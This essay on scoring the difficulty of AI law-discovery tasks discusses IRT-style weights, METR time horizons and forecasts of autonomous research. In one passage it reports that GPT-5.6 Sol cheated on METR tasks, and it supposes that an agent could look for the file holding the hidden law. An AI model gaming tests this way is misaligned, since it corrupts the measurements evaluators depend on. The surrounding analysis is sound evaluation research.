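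Large errors in such predictions can still be useful. Krsteski and Meyer found that tasks much harder than predicted could be impossible or wrongly graded, while much easier ones could be tasks the models had seen before. In law discovery, the same check could reveal laws that can't be identified from the data and altered laws that are still familiar to the models.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead give each task a level on 18 separate scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Levels start at 0 and have no upper limit. A language model used written rubrics to assign levels to 16,108 questions. Zhou and colleagues then used the results of 15 language models on these questions to estimate each model's ability on every scale. They report that the levels predicted whether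 a model would answer correctly more accurately than the question text alone did, especially for new tasks and new benchmarks.

The volume scale is useful for thinking about long formulas. Ten simple additions in one question are harder to get entirely right than one, but they require no more mathematical ability. A solver that gets each addition right 95% of the time gets all ten right only 60% of the time. Some of the difficulty of a long law or a complex system may come from this build-up of small chances of error.

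### Models of genetic programming

Researchers were predicting the performance of genetic programming well before language-model agents existed. Graff and Poli (2010), in *Practical performance models of algorithms in evolutionary program induction and other domains*, modelled several search methods on symbolic regression and on logical functions. Martínez, Trujillo and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction of expected performance for a genetic programming classifier*, give the general form of such a model:

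predicted performance = a₀ + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is the distance between the target function's outputs and those of a reference function, and the a's are weights that come from past runs. In effect, the model predicts that a program will do well on functions that resemble ones it did well on before.

These models typically summed a hundred or more features, which made them hard to interpret. In *Models of Performance of Evolutionary Program Induction Algorithms*, Graff, Poli and Flores (2013) replaced the distances with features based on differences between output values. The new models were both simpler and more accurate for most of the methods they studied.

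Martínez and colleagues point out that Graff and Poli's models predict how well a formula fits the training data, not how well it does on new data, and that models built on simple artificial problems didn't carry over to real ones. They also consider measures that sample the space of possible formulas to estimate how rough the search will be, but these can require so much sampling that it may be easier to run the program.

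Law discovery has an advantage over coding and most other fields because testers generate the laws themselves. They can count operators and hidden variables exactly instead of asking a language model to rate the task, and create as many laws as they need with any combination of properties. However, the weak results on new benchmarks suggest that a difficulty score will be much less accurate for unfamiliar kinds of laws.

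### A procedure for law discovery

A practical design could start with two levels of each of six properties: four or eight operators, zero or three irrelevant variables, zero or one hidden variable, zero or two surrounding equations, real or meaningless variable names, and low or high noise. Testers should set the noise as a share of the highest tolerable noise, which already combines noise, amount of data and range. A well-chosen half of the 64 combinations is enough to estimate the effect of each property and of every pair of properties. Five laws for each of these 32 combinations would give a test of 160 laws. The simulator in *DiscoverPhysics* could support part of this design, since testers can extend it to any force law, noise level and number of particles.

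Adding more laws improves the estimates more than adding attempts at each law. Suppose a solver makes ten attempts at each of the 160 laws and succeeds about half the time, and that laws with identical properties still differ in difficulty by about 1 logit. The standard error is then 0.19 logits for the effect of each property and about 0.37 for each interaction. Doubling the number of attempts would reduce the first figure only to 0.17, while doubling the number of laws would reduce it to 0.13.

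The solvers should include old programs and weaker language models as well as the strongest agents. Weak solvers help measure the difficulty of easy laws that strong agents always find. Language models with published weights and programs such as PySR can still be run in ten years, so they can connect future benchmarks to the same scale. Companies may withdraw models whose weights they haven't published. All solvers of one kind should have the same tools and the same budget for experiments. Ge and colleagues found that an agent's ability is roughly the sum of one number for its language model and another for its scaffold, the software and tools around the model. If this holds for law discovery, testers won't need to try every combination of model and scaffold.

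Testers can then fit a weight for each property and each pair of properties, plus a separate remainder for each law. Six properties form 15 pairs, so the fit should keep the pair weights near zero unless the data clearly support larger ones. Testers should also fit the weights separately for each family of solvers and pool them only where they agree across families.

To check the score, testers should hold out some solvers as well as whole families of laws. They can estimate each held-out solver's ability from a few dozen tasks and predict its results on the rest. On SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues found that about 40 randomly chosen tasks estimated ability nearly as well as tasks chosen by more careful methods. Testers should report the rank correlation and the error in the predicted success rates, along with the results of a baseline that ignores the laws' properties.

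Finally, testers should publish an interval for every weight and every score. If the remainders for individual laws are typically 1 logit, a law on which the score predicts 50% success could easily have a true rate of 27% or 73%. Such a score would predict the result on a single law poorly but could still predict the average over a hundred laws.

### Which properties to include

The properties need different treatment:

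| Property | How to measure it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, amount of data and range | Logarithm of the noise divided by the highest tolerable noise | All solvers, but with a separate estimate for each family |
| Close rivals | Variation that the best simple formula leaves unexplained | All solvers, on noiseless tasks only, since the noise measure already includes it |
| Hidden variables | Number, after counting their equations as part of the law | All solvers, and larger if they can't request exact readings |
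| Constants inside functions | Number of unknown values | Solvers that fit constants numerically |
| Size | Nodes, in the solver's own symbols | Separate for each family |
| Irrelevant variables | Number | Large for fixed tables, small for solvers that experiment |
| Surrounding equations | Steps needed to reverse them | Agents only, with an interaction with the law |
| Derivatives | Error in the estimated derivative | Small if the solver has a simulator or uses the weak form |
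| Familiarity | −ln p, where p is the share of correct answers without data | Language models only, with a separate measurement for each |

The score doesn't need separate entries for the total number of variables or the order of the derivatives, because other measures capture most of their effect. Labels such as "hard" don't belong in the score.

Some weights must depend on the solver, as formula size shows. In *ERBench* (2026), a test of six symbolic regression programs, PySR recovered nearly all formulas with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13. If its recovery rate fell from 95% at 2 operators to 5% at 14, each added operator lowered the log-odds of recovery by about 0.5 logits, which agrees with the earlier estimate for PySR. The other five programs recovered almost nothing, so the benchmark can't show how size affects them.

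For some solvers, difficulty doesn't rise gradually with a law's size. *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (2025) found that SISSO++, a program that lists every formula up to a set depth, recovered laws perfectly within that depth, but its search did not include more complex laws. For such a program, a yes-or-no entry for whether the law is in the search space would predict success better than any weight per operator.

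### One scale or several

A weighted sum assumes that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. This is reasonable for size and irrelevant variables, since a faster search helps with both. It is less reasonable for hidden variables, because an agent that never considers unseen quantities will miss a law that depends on one, however good it is at algebra. Zhou and colleagues' separate scales account for this limit. In their example, a system with abilities 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with demands 0, 4, 1 and 0 because its second ability is too low, even though its abilities add up to more than the demands.

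Testers should use several scales if these predict the results of held-out solvers clearly better than one scale does. Language-model agents and search programs will probably need separate scales, because familiarity affects only the agents. For agents, it is reasonable to start with one overall score and report separate results for laws with hidden variables and laws inside complex systems. A single number per model could not describe both the gap of 0.15 logits between GPT-5 and o4-mini on easy isolated laws and their gap of more than 3 logits on hard laws in complex systems.

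## From difficulty scores to forecasts of autonomous research

A forecaster can turn a difficulty score into a date by estimating each model's ability from its results, plotting the best models' abilities against their release dates, and extending the line to harder laws. Suppose the best model now succeeds half the time on laws with a score of 2, and this level rises by 2 logits a year. In three years, the best model should succeed half the time on a law with a score of 8. If the law's true difficulty is 9, the forecast is half a year too early. If progress instead slows to 1 logit a year, the forecast is three years too early. The forecaster also has to argue that a model that can find such laws can do research, which testing on simulated laws cannot establish.

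### Time horizons

The best-known forecasts of this kind measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time humans need for tasks that a model completes with 50% probability. The paper estimated this horizon at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a method that in effect scores a task's difficulty by a single property, the time a human takes to complete it. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each agent six times per task, fits a logistic curve of success against human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

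Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% intervals for the 50% horizon:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
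| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The two horizons also show how quickly difficulty rises with the time a task takes people. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% takes 1.4 logits, and the 80% horizons are about four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizons. Doubling the length of a task therefore lowers a model's chance of success by between 0.4 and 0.7 logits. On METR's fit, horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, so models have gained between 1 and 2 logits a year on a task of fixed length.

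*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

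The time a task takes people predicts a model's average success rate much better than it predicts success on any single task. GPT-5 has a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Tying fitted difficulty to human time

METR has to time people on every new set of tasks. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work. It estimates each task's difficulty from models' successes and failures alone, using the Rasch formula with a separate sharpness for each task. It then compares these difficulties with the human times for METR's 170 tasks. The logarithm of human time rises roughly linearly with difficulty (R² = 0.81), and each unit of difficulty multiplies the time by about 2.26. The fitted line can then be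 used to convert any other task's difficulty into an estimated human time.

Liu and colleagues checked the conversion on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges with known human solving times. The estimates were within a factor of two for 92.3% of the tasks, though the R² was only 0.45. They also found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every six months, close to METR's original figure of seven months.

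The straight line may not hold across all task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for the models barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line can still fit METR's tasks well despite the flat stretch in the middle, because they range from single computer operations to many hours of work.

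Testers could anchor law discovery in the same way, but they have very little human data. eggsyntax and ncase played four rounds of Numberwang against each other and found the rules in 2, 4, 5 and 11 turns. They describe these rounds as too informal for a baseline. In the experiment with Kepler's data, 14 people attempted a single law.

A useful study might take 60 altered or invented laws, so that participants can't recall the answers, and have four scientists attempt each one with the same simulator and software as the agents. At an average of four hours per attempt, this would take about 1,000 hours of skilled work. Testers would also have to record how long people worked before giving up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises METR's horizons by 28–47%. The scientists should be assigned to laws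 at random. If the best people get the hardest laws, the measured times for those laws will be too short, and ErnestScribbler warns that this bias could change even the doubling time.

Researchers would then need to check the conversion from difficulty to time separately for static laws, laws with hidden variables and laws inside larger systems. On puzzles, human time and model effort agreed within a family but not across families, so a single conversion might not fit all three types of law.

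Some long laws also wouldn't count as long tasks. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. Solvers could similarly divide up the work of finding a law that separates into five independent factors. A hidden variable makes the work harder to divide, because the solver can't interpret later experiments until it has realised that the variable exists.

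### When a scale runs out

On NewtonBench without code tools, GPT-4.1 found 5.8% of the laws and GPT-5 found 75.9%. OpenAI released the two models less than four months apart in 2025. This is a gain of 3.9 logits, and another gain of that size would raise the score to 99.4%, or about two failures in 324 tasks. Mistakes by the language model that grades the formulas would then outnumber real failures.

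The gap is a poor guide to the speed of progress because GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4.1 doesn't. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model released the same week as GPT-4.1, scored 47.8%, only 1.2 logits below GPT-5. A line from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 rises by about 12 logits a year, while a line from o4-mini to GPT-5 rises by about 4. With so few models, the forecast date depends heavily on which one the forecaster starts from.

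METR has the same problem with much longer tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the newly enlarged task set nearly saturated. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable. Generated laws have an advantage because testers can add operators or hidden variables whenever the models catch up. But no model would yet have solved the new laws, so testers would have to calculate their difficulty from the score's formula. Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model solved, because the difficulties fitted to those tasks were unreliable.

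Cheating can make results hard to interpret, even on a scale that covers a wide range of difficulty. Metavert reports that METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. In law discovery, an agent with a code interpreter might look for the file that contains the law, so the simulator should run on a separate machine.

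### Extending the trend

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, tested this step in public in January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend alone implied somewhat less than 20. By early March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The work week reported for GPT-6 Astra in November is near the top of Cotra's range, although the tasks had changed by then.

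The main problem was choosing which trend to extrapolate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January update, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Going from a work week to a work year of 2,000 hours requires 5.6 doublings, which would take 20 months at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling and more than three years at the original pace of seven months.

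Errors in the human times matter less. ErnestScribbler varied METR's analysis in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At the recent pace, that would move a forecast by about four months.

Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement. Such a scale is needed to say that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. As Fithian's bend shows, steady progress in one unit can be a sudden jump in another. Logits don't fully answer the objection, because equal changes in the log-odds of finding a law need not be equal changes in scientific ability. But a forecaster who only wants to know when models will find a particular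 kind of law can choose the units in which past progress was steadiest, and test that choice by predicting later models' results.

Forecasts of law discovery have an extra source of error, because the forecaster extrapolates the difficulty score as well as the trend. Weights fitted to laws with at most one hidden variable may not hold for laws with four. If the true difficulty of such laws is 3 logits higher than the weighted sum, and AI ability grows by 1 to 2 logits a year, the forecast is 1.5 to 3 years too early.

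### From simulated laws to research

When an AI is tested on a simulated law, the tester knows the answer, states the question and makes experiments easy to run. Real research usually has none of these conditions, and evidence from other kinds of work suggests that their absence matters a lot.

METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Its November update included the task of designing an AI evaluation that METR could use, which has no checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Models are improving at this task, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

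OpenAI's records of its own research give a more direct comparison. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents finished without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A line through each month's two figures, in logits against the logarithm of time, puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It doubled about every five months, almost as fast as on METR's tasks, but from a far lower level. The 80% horizon hardly moved, going from 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because each line has only two points, but Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds slow growth at 80%. Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks are 33 times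 those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times those in Google's.

These ratios probably overstate the models' weakness. Some real assignments are impossible or badly explained, and a researcher may step in when the agent would have succeeded without help. But research involves many steps that depend on each other, so the 80% horizon may matter more for autonomy than the 50% one.

Simulations can imitate some of what is missing. Testers can leave out the question, as Yang and colleagues did when they invited models to explore. Testers can also penalize each experiment. GPT-6 Astra sometimes ran dozens of experiments to find one altered law, which is easy in a simulator but could take a laboratory months. Inventing a concept is harder to imitate. Hiding a variable comes closest, since the solver has to propose a quantity that nobody has named, but the tester has still decided that such a quantity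 exists.

People still largely decide what to study, even at the leading AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

### Open problems in mathematics

Results in mathematics show that AI can succeed on problems whose answers nobody knows. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It solved or made progress on about 9% of them. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error the day after posting them.

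OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). So at least in mathematics, AI can invent what it needs to answer a question people have posed. But AI has an advantage in mathematics that it lacks in empirical science, because a computer can check a formal proof, while a law that fits all the data may still be wrong.

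Difficulty scores fitted to earlier results could not have predicted which problems would be solved, because they can't rank problems that no model has solved. A forecaster would have needed properties known in advance, such as how long a problem had been open, how many papers discussed it, or how closely it resembled solved problems. Reputation alone would have been a poor guide, since it would have put the Unique Games Conjecture among the last to be solved.

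A researcher could test whether any combination of such properties would have worked by fitting weights on half of the 4,000 problems, using only information from before October, and predicting the other half. This requires the full list, including the 3,600 or so problems on which the model made no progress. Researchers' weak predictions for new benchmarks in coding and other fields suggest modest success at best. A forecaster might still have predicted the overall rate of 9% from the results of earlier models on similar lists, which is enough for many purposes.

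### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

*'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. Developers would train a model only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The properties in a difficulty score are a poor guide to how hard it would be to discover general relativity. The main anomaly in the data, which was small and well known, was that Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicts. The astronomer Asaph Hall had noticed in 1894 that changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016 would account for it, so a program that searched for a formula to fit Mercury's orbit could have stopped there. Einstein instead started from the principle that gravity and acceleration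 have the same local effects. His equations fit on one line in tensor notation, which mathematicians had developed by 1901, but written out in full they are ten linked partial differential equations. Most of the difficulty lay in seeing that this notation was the right one for gravity.

Like any very hard task, the test is of limited use as a point on a scale because failure reveals almost nothing about how far away success is. Testers could make it more informative by revealing Einstein's steps one at a time and recording how many the model needs. They could also train models with earlier cut-off dates and ask for easier discoveries, such as special relativity from what was known in 1904.

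Training a model only on old texts raises two further problems. Later knowledge can leak in through misdated scans, modern introductions to old books, or the examples developers use to teach the model to answer questions. The model may also fail because it is weak in general, since far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on. Testers should first check that it can reproduce derivations physicists already knew in 1911.

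### Whether to publish such evaluations

The objection that a good benchmark speeds up AI development is especially strong for law discovery. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its scores, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because computers can check the answers. A program that generates any number of laws, grades the results and sorts the laws by difficulty could be used with little change to train models in scientific discovery.

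Testers can't avoid this risk simply by holding back effort, because a test run without good tools underestimates what models can do. Numberwang took the cautious approach. It did not train models on the task, give them worked examples or build software around them, so the models' low scores may partly reflect that choice.

They argue for testing because safety researchers now have to divide limited resources among very different timelines, and would divide them differently if they knew whether current methods lead directly to human-level AI. This benefit depends on people changing their plans in response to the results. The evaluation could also do harm by adding to what developers already have, but it may add little, since several groups have published generators of artificial laws and a large company could easily write its own.

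The forecasts also retain much of their value if testers publish less. Testers can release the weights, the results and a few sample laws, and keep the generator and most of the laws private, as METR does with some of its tasks. Outsiders could then use the forecasts but not fully check them, so an independent group would need access to the private laws. Secrecy also protects the measurement by preventing later models from training on the laws.
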